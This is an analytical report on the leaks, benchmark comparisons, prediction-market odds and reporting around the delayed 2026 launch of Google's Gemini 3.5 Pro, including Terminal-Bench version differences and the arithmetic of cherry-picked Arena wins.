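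Google tested every model on MRCR itself, and there is little sign that this favoured Gemini. It reported 94.8% for GPT-5.5, higher than the 92.1% simple average of the results OpenAI published for five length ranges up to 128,000 tokens.

Google gave no rival scores at one million tokens and said that the test did not fit in the context windows of non-Gemini models. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 with a one-million-token window and reported 74.0% for prompts of 512,000 to one million tokens. The Gemini models scored about 26% at one million tokens. OpenAI's figure includes many shorter prompts, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that GPT-5.5 was much better at using a very long context. Someone who saw only Google's table might have thought that Gemini had no competition at that length.

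Finally, results vary by chance. Anthropic and Harbor, which maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, both ran GPT-5.5 in the same harness at the same reasoning setting. Anthropic got 83% and Harbor got 81%. The leaderboard's margin of error for most models is between two and three points.

### A comparison that goes wrong

In April, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. In May, Google announced that Flash had scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Because the companies used different versions of the test, the 6.5-point gap isn't a direct comparison of the two models.

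The Terminal-Bench team (2026) released version 2.1 on 6 May after finding faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, and others gave the model too little memory or time. In one case, the instructions specified a database query in one dialect of SQL but the automatic tests required another, so a model could follow the instructions and still fail.

Correcting these faults raised most scores. Snorkel AI lists 14 combinations of model and harness on both versions, and the average gain is 4.8 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 63.0% to 70.7% in Terminus 2, although the model had not changed. That gain is bigger than Flash's lead over 3.1 Pro in Google's table.

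The scores for GPT-5.5 and Flash came from different versions of the benchmark and different set-ups. If only the version had differed, GPT-5.5's true lead would probably be larger than 6.5 points, because its score came from the harder version. But Google used Terminus 2, while OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 in its own research environment. When Vals AI ran GPT-5.5 on version 2.0 in Terminus 2, the model scored 73.2%, 9.5 points less than OpenAI had reported.

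A fair comparison uses the same benchmark version and harness for both models. On version 2.1 with the Terminus 2 harness, GPT-5.5 scored 78.2% and Flash 76.2% according to Google's table, and 76.4% and 74.2% according to Vals AI. GPT-5.5 therefore leads by about two points, which is within the margin of error.

Terminus 2 is arguably the wrong tool for judging GPT-5.5, because OpenAI's customers use Codex. With Codex, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A fair comparison would also run Flash in Google's own tool, Antigravity, but Google published no Terminal-Bench score for that combination.

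Changing the version affects the models' scores more than their order. Buchanan and colleagues compared 19 combinations on both versions and found a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking of two models on version 2.0 is usually safer to carry over than the size of the gap between them.

### What Gemini 3.5 Pro needed in order to lead

The scores give a rough idea of how good Gemini 3.5 Pro had to be to beat its rivals. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, run in Terminus 2, Flash was already at 76.2%, close to GPT-5.5 at 78.2% and Fable 5 at 80.5%. Pro would have needed about 83% to lead by more than the margin of error.

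In reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Pro had to beat its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, by about eight points on ARC-AGI-2 to pass GPT-5.5, and by more than five on Humanity's Last Exam to pass Opus 4.8. It also needed to gain ten points on MRCR at up to 128,000 tokens. The required gains were large, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had gained 46 points on ARC-AGI-2 over its own predecessor.

The rival models were much harder to match on SWE-Bench Pro. Gemini 3.5 Pro needed to score 15 points higher than 3.1 Pro to match Opus 4.8, and nearly 26 points higher to match Fable 5. Gemini 3.5 Flash had improved on Gemini 3 Flash by only 5.5 points, from 49.6% to 55.1%.

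If 3.5 Pro had improved on 3.1 Pro by the same amount as Flash improved on Gemini 3 Flash, it would have scored about 51% on Humanity's Last Exam and 95% on MRCR, slightly ahead of every rival in the table. Its GDPval-AA rating would have been about 1766, level with GPT-5.5 but well behind Opus 4.8. On SWE-Bench Pro it would have scored 59.7%, a little above GPT-5.5 but below even Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had already replaced.

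This estimate is crude and probably too high, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two months after Gemini 3 Flash and probably already included some of the same improvements. The method also fails on ARC-AGI-2, where it gives a score above 100%. Still, it shows why coding was the most likely weak point. At the rate of progress Google had just achieved with Flash, the new model could have led in some kinds of reasoning and still trailed Opus 4.8 by about ten points at changing real software.

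How far Gemini 3.5 Pro appeared to trail its rivals would also have depended on its release date. On 10 June, Google would have had to compare it with Fable 5, which scored 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. Two weeks later, with Fable 5 suspended, Google could have argued that the model to beat was Opus 4.8, at 69.2%. But Google did not control the suspension and could not know how long it would last, and by 1 July Fable 5's score was again the one that mattered to customers.

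## June 2026: the benchmark leaks and what they contained

The most widely repeated leak about Gemini 3.5 Pro appeared on 11 June 2026, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Geeky Gadgets, a technology news site, wrote that the model trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in advanced reasoning, coding and long tasks. Its source was an online channel called Universe of AI. The page's description for search engines includes the words "leaked benchmarks".

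The article contains no benchmark scores and names no test or document. It attributes the findings to "initial testing" without identifying the testers or explaining how they got access to the model. Nobody appears to have published the missing details in a table, video or set of figures.

Some of the leak was favourable. Geeky Gadgets reported that the model was better than earlier Geminis at combining text with images and at drawing in SVG, a format that describes pictures in code. To draw a bicycle in SVG, a model has to write the position, size and colour of every line and circle, usually without seeing the result. Geeky Gadgets also mentioned stricter content filters, which might make the model safer but less flexible.

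Geeky Gadgets expected the model to cost more than its competitors. Of the main price guesses then in circulation, only Tech Times' $15 and $60 per million tokens was higher than the price of Fable 5. Geeky Gadgets may have picked up that guess, which was five days old. A week later, FutureSearch's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026) called it "the $15 and $60 rumor going around" and gave its own estimate of $4.33 and $24.33. By early July, according to 卜's *谷歌要放大招?*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, Geeky Gadgets instead expected Google to pitch the model as good value for companies that watch their costs.

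### The comparison with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5

On 11 June, almost nobody could have checked whether another model trailed GPT-5.6, either by running both on the same tasks or by comparing their scores on the same test. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 fifteen days later (Willison, 2026) and at first gave it to only about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). The general release followed on 9 July, according to *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

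Rumours about GPT-5.6 were already several weeks old. In mid-May, AI Fire's *Gemini 3.2 Pro Leaked?* reported that OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI later wrote that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses before the launch, and outside testers may have taken part. So someone could have tried both GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Pro early, but would have needed access to unreleased products from two competing companies.

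The comparison could also have come from Arena, where laboratories sometimes enter unreleased models under code names and visitors try to identify them. In that case, the identities of both models were guesses. Or Geeky Gadgets and its source may have assumed that OpenAI's next model would be better than Google's. That seems the most likely explanation, since it requires no access to unreleased models or data.

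The name "GPT-5.6" was also ambiguous, because it turned out to cover three models. Sol is the flagship, Terra the middle model, and Luna the cheapest. OpenAI described Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which had been on sale since April. A Gemini model that trailed Sol might still have been among the best in the world, but one that trailed Terra would have been behind GPT-5.5 too. Geeky Gadgets did not distinguish between the three, and probably could not have before OpenAI announced the names.

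Fable 5 was on sale on 11 June. Anthropic had published its own scores for the model two days earlier, and independent results were starting to appear. Doroshenko, who compiles new benchmark results in a newsletter, listed Fable 5 at 1510 on Arena's text ranking, six points above the next model. On SimpleBench, a set of trick questions that test common-sense reasoning, it scored 81.9, compared with 79.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

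The leak named no reasoning test, which matters because Gemini 3.5 Pro could easily have led on one and trailed on another. Google's February model had apparently held the top score on SimpleBench until Fable 5 arrived, but it was about eight points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2.

### "Bidirectional processing and code infilling"

The one specific reason Geeky Gadgets gave for the supposed weakness in coding was the model's "limitations in bidirectional processing and code infilling". Infilling means writing the middle of a text whose beginning and end already exist. For example, a function might start by reading a list of invoices and end with the line "return total". The missing lines have to add up the invoices and store the result as "total", or the last line will fail.

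This is a strange criticism of Gemini 3.5 Pro in particular, because most large language models work in one direction. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce text one token at a time from left to right. The probability of a text *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on is

P(*x*₁ | prompt) × P(*x*₂ | prompt, *x*₁) × P(*x*₃ | prompt, *x*₁, *x*₂) × …

Each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, this kind of model also cannot revise a token after producing it.

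An autoregressive model can still do infilling, because the programmer's software puts the code from both sides of the gap into the prompt. There is no public evidence that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 generates text non-autoregressively, so a lack of bidirectional processing would not explain why Gemini 3.5 Pro trailed them.

Google did have a model that works in both directions, and it had announced it one day before the article. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, introduced an experimental model that anyone can download. It uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators, which start with visual noise and turn it into a picture step by step. DiffusionGemma starts with a "canvas" of 256 random tokens and improves all of them at once:

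1. The model looks at the whole canvas and calculates, for each of the 256 positions, how probable every token in its vocabulary is.
2. It draws a new token for every position from those probabilities.
3. Tokens that suit their surroundings tend to survive. Where a token's probability drops too low, the model replaces it with another random one.
4. The model repeats this until the text settles, then adds the finished block to the prompt and starts a new canvas.

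*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) explains that the model also carries its predictions from each pass to the next. The model therefore has a record of its earlier predictions as well as the tokens it drew.

During these passes, every position can draw on every other, including later ones, through bidirectional attention. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag illustrate its use with sudoku, where the right digit for one square depends on squares later in the grid. They write that it brings "significant advantages" for tasks such as in-line editing and code infilling.

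In the same article, Geeky Gadgets credited DiffusionGemma with "inline editing and code infilling", so it praised one Google model for a feature and criticized another for lacking it, in wording very close to Google's announcement from the day before. A mix-up seems likely. Universe of AI may have discussed both models together and explained what DiffusionGemma can do that ordinary models can't, and the writer may have taken this as criticism of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

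That is an inference, and neither Geeky Gadgets nor the channel is known to have confirmed it. A tester could also have found that Gemini 3.5 Pro was bad at filling gaps in code. The article's description of DiffusionGemma is otherwise accurate, including its speed and lower output quality, so the writer was not careless throughout. But infilling is the only detail about coding in the article. If that detail belongs to DiffusionGemma, the article contains no specific evidence that Gemini 3.5 Pro was weak at programming.

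### How numbers became attached to the model

卜 wrote on 6 July that earlier leaked benchmark data had shown clear weaknesses in reasoning, coding and long tasks, and had placed the model behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the overall ranking. This was probably the same leak that Geeky Gadgets described in June, since 卜 lists the same weaknesses and cites that site on other points. 卜's account makes the leak sound more substantial than the June article did, which has no data and no overall ranking.

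The precise scores for Gemini 3.5 Pro that circulated in June were predictions. The fullest set came from FutureSearch on 18 June. Each forecast has a central figure and a range that the forecaster thought 80% likely to contain the true result.

| Test | Forecast for Gemini 3.5 Pro | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 83.8% | 77–88% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 49.9% | 46–55% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 55–67 |
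| Epoch Capabilities Index, with Deep Think | 160 | 156–162 |

The last of these combines about forty benchmarks, and a score of 160 on it would have put Gemini 3.5 Pro one point behind Fable 5. FutureSearch clearly labelled the numbers as forecasts. Without that label and the ranges, the middle column would look just like a leaked score sheet.

The forecast was also more favourable than the leak on coding. FutureSearch did not specify a version or harness for Terminal-Bench, but its forecast of 83.8% would have put the model roughly level with Fable 5.

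Another rumour was that private testers had seen the model pull ahead at few-shot learning (picking up a new task from a few examples). The software developer Mejba Ahmed looked into it in early July and found no method, inspectable numbers or named source (*Gemini 3.5 Pro: DeepMind's High-Stakes Comeback*, 2026).

### "Snow Bunny", January 2026

Leaks about the next generation of Gemini had started months before Google announced it, and the early ones were much more flattering. On 30 January, Anna (2026) wrote about a checkpoint code-named "Snow Bunny" in *Google Gemini 3.5(Snow Bunny) Leaked*, an article on the blog of CometAPI, which sells access to AI models. A technology blogger, Pankaj Kumar, had posted screenshots and logs in which the model seemed to write 3,000 lines of working code from one prompt. The code was for an emulator, a program that runs Nintendo Game Boy games on another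 machine. Anna's article includes Python code for an emulator, but only as a "conceptual snippet" of what the model might write.

This leak included scores, unlike the June article. Someone called Leo, who maintains a lateral-thinking test called Hieroglyph, posted a score of 80 to 88% for one variant of the model. Anna put GPT-5.2 at 55% on that test and Claude Opus 4.5 at about 50%. The model also reportedly scored over 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and produced about 218 tokens per second.

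The Hieroglyph result was the best evidence in the leak because both the test and the tester were named. However, it is unclear whether the eight-point range came from several runs, several variants or a small number of questions.

The other figures are less impressive than they looked. Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond in November, so "over 90%" may not have been an improvement. Anna's estimate of about 85% for GPT-5.2 was below the 88.1% Google had reported for the older GPT-5.1, which made the gap between Google and OpenAI look larger. The leak also put the input price of Gemini 3.5 Flash at roughly $0.50 per million tokens, a third of what Google charged when the model came out in May.

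It is also doubtful that Snow Bunny was Gemini 3.5 Pro. Anna called it "Gemini 3.5" and expected a release in February, but Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro that month. Snow Bunny's reported speed is close to the 204 tokens per second of Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the checkpoint was genuine, it could have been an early version of 3.1 Pro or 3.5 Flash.

Ullah nevertheless presented the same leak as news about "Gemini 3.5 Pro". In this undated version, Ullah described the Hieroglyph result as "around 80% on tough reasoning tests", without naming the test, and added a score of 75.40% for GPT-5.2 that is not in Anna's article. Ullah also called GPT-5.2 unreleased, whereas Anna had counted it among the leading models at the time.

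### "Cappuccino" and the unnamed staff

Another code name, "Cappuccino", appeared four days before Google's May conference. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak*, an English summary of a report that the Chinese outlets 36Kr and Xinzhiyuan published on 15 May, traces it to a post by a user called Lentils. Hours earlier, people following the leaks were still talking about a "Gemini 3.2". AI Fire also used that name, for a Pro model that drew more precise SVG pictures but was not yet good at designing user interfaces. Observers were therefore unsure which model they were looking at, or whether there was more than one.

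The main claim about Cappuccino was that it roughly matched GPT-5.5, again without a named test. Part of this came from Bindu Reddy, the chief executive of the AI company Abacus.AI, but Reddy was describing a smaller model, "3.2 Flash", as close to GPT-5.5 in coding and reasoning and much cheaper. If that was the model Google launched four days later as Gemini 3.5 Flash, Reddy was roughly right about coding but too generous about reasoning, since Flash trailed GPT-5.5 by about 13 points on ARC-AGI-2. Neither result is much evidence of how the Pro model performs.

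Other sources in the same report thought the new Gemini was about as good as GPT-5.5 overall but might not be a qualitative leap. A post of 19 June quoted unnamed DeepMind staff as saying that the model was "not the step change" needed. DeepMind staff could have known this, so the post would be better evidence than a channel's summary of somebody's tests. But readers could not check that the speakers existed or had used the latest checkpoint.

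The remark is also vague enough that Google's staff could reasonably have said it of a model that led some reasoning rankings but trailed in coding.

### The screenshots of July

In early July the leaks became flattering again. On 6 July a user on X, @HarshithLucky3, posted what was supposedly a screenshot from Arena in which Gemini 3.5 Pro beat Fable 5 on its high reasoning setting. The task was to draw a simple card-payment machine in SVG, seen from an angle. Two videos comparing the models' web designs followed, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 3.5 Pro曝200万Tokens上下文，前端部分AI测试赶超Claude Fable 5* (2026). Others posted a floating island in 3D, a playable running game of about 800 lines and a moon landing. 卜 reported that some developers described the model as "mogging" its rivals at this kind of work, slang for completely outclassing them.

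Ahmed could not verify that any of these came from Gemini 3.5 Pro, and said that someone might have picked the best of fifty attempts or used a different model. The names and origins that people give to anonymous models on Arena are "almost always community guesswork". Ahmed still found the pictures plausible, because Google's models had been improving faster at visual code than at long programming jobs.

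The effect of picking the best attempts can be calculated. On 23 July 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini跌出全球排名前十* (2026) reported ratings from Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was first with 1677 points. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google had released two days earlier, was twelfth with 1537. With a gap of 140 points, the Elo formula gives the lower-rated model this share of the votes between the two:

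1 / (1 + 10^(140/400)) ≈ 0.31

Suppose a fan of the weaker model tries ten prompts and plans to post only the wins. The fan has about a 97.5% chance of at least one win (1 − 0.69^10) and a 64% chance of three or more, which is enough for a convincing thread. Even with a gap of 300 points, the chance of at least one win is about 81%.

A win selected in this way is almost worthless as evidence. Suppose a new model is either 140 points better than its rival or 140 points worse, and nobody knows which. If a tester tries one prompt and posts the result whatever it is, a win is 2.2 times as likely from the better model as from the worse one (69% against 31%). If the tester tries ten prompts and posts only a win, the screenshot would look the same, but the ratio falls to 1.03, because the better model will almost certainly win at least once and the worse model will do so 97.5% of the time.

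These figures assume that the votes are independent and that the rating gap is the same for every kind of prompt. In practice, a model can be unusually good at SVG and poor at everything else, and the leaks suggested something like this about Gemini 3.5 Pro. The 140-point gap is only an example, because no Arena rating for Gemini 3.5 Pro appeared. By the same arithmetic, someone who wanted to leak examples of a strong model failing would seldom need more than ten prompts either.

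The July leaks were consistent with the June claim about hard tasks. 卜 quoted a leaker who said the model still could not beat Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 at the most difficult agentic work. 卜's article relies partly on Geeky Gadgets and Universe of AI, so it may be repeating the original source rather than independently confirming the claim.

### The model card that leaked in November 2025

A leak about an earlier Google model was much better evidence than this. On 18 November 2025, the day Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, a user on X called cheaty posted a screenshot of the model card before the official announcement. The post included a link to the Google page hosting the document and an archived copy, according to BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch*. Google took the page down, but the archived copy remained available.

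Kellogg copied the card's results in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*. The card listed 20 tests, with scores for Gemini 3 Pro, its predecessor and models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also gave some of the test conditions. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using the Terminus 2 harness. Readers could compare the rivals' scores with results that were already public.

The card also included results that Google had little reason to advertise. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% on SWE-Bench Verified, just behind GPT-5.1 at 76.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%. Its MRCR score fell from 77.0% to 26.3% when the input grew to a million tokens. A fan promoting the model would probably have left these results out, though a forger could have invented them.

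Google's launch post confirmed twelve of the leaked scores within hours. Its chart of results on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 gives the same numbers as the leaked card for the four models that appear in both. BGR had advised readers not to treat the card as official until the launch, since Google could update the numbers before then.

Nobody could have checked the Geeky Gadgets article in this way, even if Google had released Gemini 3.5 Pro the next day. Its claim that the model trails in "advanced reasoning" could mean that the model trails on one test or on all of them, by any amount, so almost any set of scores would have fitted the article.

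### What the June leaks supported

The June leak's main claim, that Gemini 3.5 Pro trailed in coding, may well have been true. In July the press reported that coding had delayed the model, as in Clubic's *Google contraint de retarder Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026). But weak coding was already the most natural guess from Google's published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so someone without inside information could have made the same claim. A reader who knew those scores therefore had little reason to become more confident of it on 11 June.

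The claim about reasoning was harder to guess, because reasoning had been the clearest strength of Gemini 3.1 Pro. A test result would have made it news, but nobody showed one, so it remained an unknown tester's assertion.

The reports of better SVG drawing had somewhat more support. They had appeared in May, before the Geeky Gadgets article and apparently from different people, and they were based on pictures that anyone could look at. In June it was reasonable to believe that some Gemini model in testing drew better than the ones on sale, but it was less certain that this model was Gemini 3.5 Pro.

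The leaks gave no basis for estimating how far behind Gemini 3.5 Pro was. Even an accurate test in early June would have measured an unfinished checkpoint. A company deciding whether to wait for the model would have learned more by trying Gemini 3.5 Flash on its own code.

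## 24 June 2026: the launch moves to July

On 24 June, Business Insider reported that Google had moved its target for launching Gemini 3.5 Pro from June to July, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Google had not announced a postponement, and a spokesperson declined to comment. IT之家 published a Chinese summary of the report at 6:45 a.m. Beijing time on 25 June.

According to the summary, Google wanted more time to collect feedback from early testers and adjust the model. It especially wanted more examples of real business use. Some people could already try the model through Antigravity, Google's coding platform, and on Arena. The new model was expected to be better at long tasks and at running agents. The Chinese wording suggests tasks involving long texts, but Business Insider may have meant tasks with many steps.

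Google was also using customers' feedback on Gemini 3.5 Flash to improve the Pro model. One complaint was that Flash used up tokens too fast, which would matter more in an expensive model. If Gemini 3.5 Pro had used as many tokens as Flash and had the same price per token as Gemini 3.1 Pro, running the Artificial Analysis index on it would have cost about $2,070, more than twice as much as on 3.1 Pro. A developer can train a model to reason more briefly, but then has to check that its answers are no worse.

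People could try the model in two places, Arena and Antigravity, which produce different kinds of feedback. Google learns from Arena votes which answer people prefer, but little about whether the result is useful at work. In Antigravity, a programmer may spend hours using the model on a real project, so it was the more likely source if Google wanted business examples.

This partly supports the Business Insider writer's theory from May that Google was holding the model back to learn from programmers' use of Antigravity. In June an unnamed source connected the wait with testers' feedback. But IT之家's summary mentions Google's weakness in coding only as background, not as the reason for the new date.

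If the report's source was right, at least one version of Gemini 3.5 Pro was on Arena by late June, so some of the pictures users posted in July could have been genuine. The summary does not mention the preview on Vertex AI that Codersera had described.

### How the story changed as others repeated it

Chinese news sites reported the story within hours. 环球网 changed the emphasis with its headline, *为解决Token消耗短板，谷歌 Gemini 3.5 Pro 推迟至 7 月升级上线* (2026), which says Google postponed the model to fix its token consumption. In IT之家's account, token use was one piece of feedback among others, and it concerned Flash.

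Enterprise DNA (2026), an AI consultancy, wrote that "multiple outlets" had confirmed Business Insider's report. The two Chinese articles do not confirm it, because both simply credit Business Insider. Enterprise DNA also wrote that the "headline specs have not changed" and listed the rumoured context window and prices, none of which Google had announced.

The consultancy called the postponement "a defined, short delay" and advised companies that they would have three comparable frontier models to choose from by July. But the July date was an internal target described by an unnamed source, which is a weak basis for a purchasing plan. Google had already missed a date its chief executive had given publicly, and it had not publicly committed to July.

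### The second delay

June was the first release date Google gave for Gemini 3.5 Pro, so the move to July was, strictly speaking, the first postponement. Many people counted it as the second because they had expected the model at Google's conference in May, as PYMNTS's *Google Gemini Launch Delayed as Tech Falls Short of Internal Goals* (2026) noted. Business Insider had used the word "delayed" in a headline the day after the conference.

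The difference affects how late the model seems. On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that Google was "months behind schedule", in the words of Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026). The report came only 16 days after the June deadline but 58 days after the conference, which fits the phrase much better. Bloomberg's sources may therefore have been counting from the conference, or from an earlier internal date that Google never published.

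### What Google said before the end of July

Li, the editor of the news site 9to5Google, wrote in mid-July that June, Google's own deadline, had ended without an update from the company.

On 16 July, Google pushed back on the record against Bloomberg's report, as Android Authority (2026) noted. It did not offer a new launch date, and there was still none four days later, according to Abdullahi's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here*. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the model was still in testing in July.

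The July target therefore rests on Business Insider's sources. They may well have described Google's plan accurately, since a company can miss an internal target. They may also have known only part of the reason for the delay. Collecting feedback and making adjustments sounds like weeks of work, but Google reportedly changed the model's training data in late June, which suggests more extensive work.

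### What forecasters expected

In early June, most people betting on the release date thought Google would keep its promise. On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 85 cents implies a probability of about 85%. Orrery's *Will the next Google Gemini Pro model be released by June 5*, a page that tracks these prices, showed an 85% chance of a release by 30 June and 95% by 31 July. Google missed both dates, an outcome to which traders had given about a 5% chance.

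Polymarket traders could also bet on the exact release day in a separate contract, *Next Google Gemini Pro Model released on...?* On 13 June, they gave a 12% chance of no release by the end of the month. They favoured 30 June (25%) and 23 June (23%), possibly because both were Tuesdays and Google had launched Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on Tuesdays.

Even if the 88% was accurate for the contract, it overstated the chance of a Gemini 3.5 Pro release, because other models could also count. The rules allowed any newly released Gemini model with "Pro" in its name, as well as the full release of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was still in preview. A public preview of Gemini 3.5 Pro would also have counted, but private access would not, so the tests in Antigravity and on Arena did not settle the bet.

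These markets were also small. By 13 June, traders had exchanged $114,630 in the contract on the exact release day, spread over 30 possible outcomes. In the contract on a release by 5 June, they traded only about $360 in a day. With so little trading, a few people can move the price, and someone with good information has little to gain by correcting it. Traders may not have been well informed either. A commentary on Polymarket's page stated that Pichai had aimed for "general availability" in June and that Google was testing a two-million-token context, neither of which Google had said.

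FindSkill's mid-June figure of 50 to 55% is hard to reconcile with Polymarket's 88%. The odds may have fallen in the days after 13 June, or FindSkill may have looked at a different market. By about 1 July, Orrery showed a 2% chance that a new Pro model would be out by the end of that day. Anyone who bought "No release by June 30" for 12 cents on 13 June got back about eight times the price.

Forecasters outside the markets were less sure of the date. FutureSearch assumed a release in "late June or July" when it predicted the model's score on Terminal-Bench.

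Some observers were already wondering in early June why the model was taking so long. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, remarked on the slow pace of Google's Pro releases. Google had released Gemini 3.1 Pro 93 days after Gemini 3 Pro, but by the end of June, 3.1 Pro had gone 131 days without a successor. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.8 only six weeks after Opus 4.7, though that was a smaller step than Google was attempting.

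AI commentator Andrew Curran guessed that the model was in a safety review. This became more plausible later in the month, when the US government restricted access to both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. But IT之家's summary of Business Insider's report does not list a safety review among the reasons sources gave for the move to July.

### Whether the leaks caused the postponement

Geeky Gadgets published its unfavourable leak thirteen days before Business Insider reported the new date. A reader who saw the stories in that order could easily have concluded that Google delayed the launch because of the bad publicity.

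| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | Google promises the model for "next month" | Google, on the record |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, on the record |
| 11 June | Geeky Gadgets reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro trails its rivals | An online channel and unidentified testers |
| 24 June | Business Insider reports that the target is now July | People familiar with the matter |
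| 16 July | Bloomberg reports that work on coding is holding the model up | People familiar with the matter |
| 23 July | Axios reports that low morale is delaying models | Current and former Google DeepMind employees |

The leaks are not among the reasons in the last three rows. Business Insider's sources cited testers' feedback, and Bloomberg's cited the model's abilities, especially in coding. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) drew on conversations with half a dozen current and former employees. People willing to tell reporters about low morale would have had little reason to hide a reaction to bad publicity. But they might not have known about one if only a few executives made the decision.

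Nobody has published the date when Google decided to wait, so the order of events is weaker evidence than it looks. Business Insider learned of the decision by 24 June, but Google could have made it days or weeks earlier, possibly before the leak appeared.

Leaks about Gemini were also so frequent that almost any delay would have followed one. The "Snow Bunny" leak came in January and the "Cappuccino" leak in May, and more followed in July. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash four days after the Cappuccino leak, and it launched Gemini 3 Pro the same day its model card leaked. The July leaks were mostly flattering, so July would have been a good time to launch Gemini 3.5 Pro if online opinion had been the main obstacle, but Google did not release it then either.

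Google also probably learned nothing from the June leak. The company had its own test results and feedback from its testers, and its staff had used the model since at least May. The Geeky Gadgets article added no scores. It could have affected Google only through the model's reputation, for example by convincing executives that a launch would go badly. That is possible, but a vague article based on an online channel seems a weak reason to break a promise Pichai had made to a conference audience.

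Fable 5 is a more plausible outside influence. It came out two days before the leak and raised the standard Google's model had to meet in coding. But its suspension on 12 June gave Google a reason to launch quickly, while the strongest competitor was unavailable. There is no direct evidence that Google weighed either point.

Trailing a rival would not by itself have forced Google to wait. FutureSearch still assumed a release by July, even though its central forecast for Gemini 3.5 Pro on Terminal-Bench was about 81.5%, compared with 84.6% for Fable 5. Google had also released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, although that model was well behind Claude Opus 4.6 at professional work.

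The simplest explanation is that the leak and the postponement had a common cause. If the model was struggling with code, testers could have noticed and talked about it, and Google could have decided to keep working on it. The two events would then have happened close together even if nobody at Google had read the article. Wider testing could also have contributed to both, since each additional tester can send Google feedback and can also leak.

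This explanation assumes that the leak came from someone who had used the model, which nobody has established. If Geeky Gadgets' source was guessing, the leak and the postponement may be unrelated. Showing that the leak caused the delay would require evidence from inside Google, such as a message from after 11 June in which an executive cites the coverage as a reason to wait.

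## 16 July 2026: the coding problem and the other explanations

On 16 July, three weeks after Business Insider reported the July target, Bloomberg published the first detailed account of what was wrong with Gemini 3.5 Pro. Julia Love and Davey Alba wrote that Google was months behind schedule because it "has been taking time to try to improve its capabilities, particularly in coding". Siegler's *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans* quoted that sentence and several longer passages from the article.

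Bloomberg relied on different people for different claims. "People familiar with the matter" gave the reason for the delay. Ten current and former employees described frustration among engineers, researchers and managers, many of whom feared that Google would lose ground to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*, the most specific detail came from one person, who said that Google changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, with disappointing results. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* attributed the claim of a coding shortfall to all ten employees, which makes the evidence look stronger than it was.

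The kind of data Google changed is not public. Training data for coding can be finished programs, from which a model learns what good code looks like, or tasks with automatic tests, which are used in reinforcement learning. New tasks may improve a model less than expected because they are so easy that it learns nothing from them, so hard that it almost never earns a reward, or more like a benchmark than the work programmers actually do.

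Customers gave Bloomberg mixed opinions of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model they had in the meantime. A product manager at the design company Figma praised its speed and quality. Freddy Vega, who runs the education company Platzi, said it was slower and more expensive than the previous Flash and still far behind its competitors. His team had switched to Anthropic.

### Google's reply

Google neither confirmed nor denied that coding was the reason for the delay. A spokesperson told Reuters, in a statement Babu reported, that Google was testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model and other models with partners, was "productively engaged with the U.S. government" and was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models". A longer version of the statement, translated into Chinese on 凤凰网, says the talks with the government were about model testing and the overall framework for it.

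So some outside partners had the model by mid-July. Google had not made clear in May whether any did. This does not confirm Codersera's story about a May preview for cloud customers, because Google did not say who the partners were or when they had started using the model.

### Weak coding

This is the best-supported explanation, partly because Google itself admitted the weakness. In May, Pichai said the company was "a bit behind" the best models in agentic coding. According to Search Engine Journal, he linked this to Google's lack of a coding product for developers that would generate the kind of data competitors were getting. In August, a Google spokesperson also told Fortune that the company needed to improve in coding and agentic work.

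In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers at Google DeepMind blamed the delays on a failure to make coding a priority. One of them dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. "They dropped the ball a little bit," the engineer said, and by the time a company notices something like that, months have passed. An employee who had worked on model training gave Axios much the same account in July.

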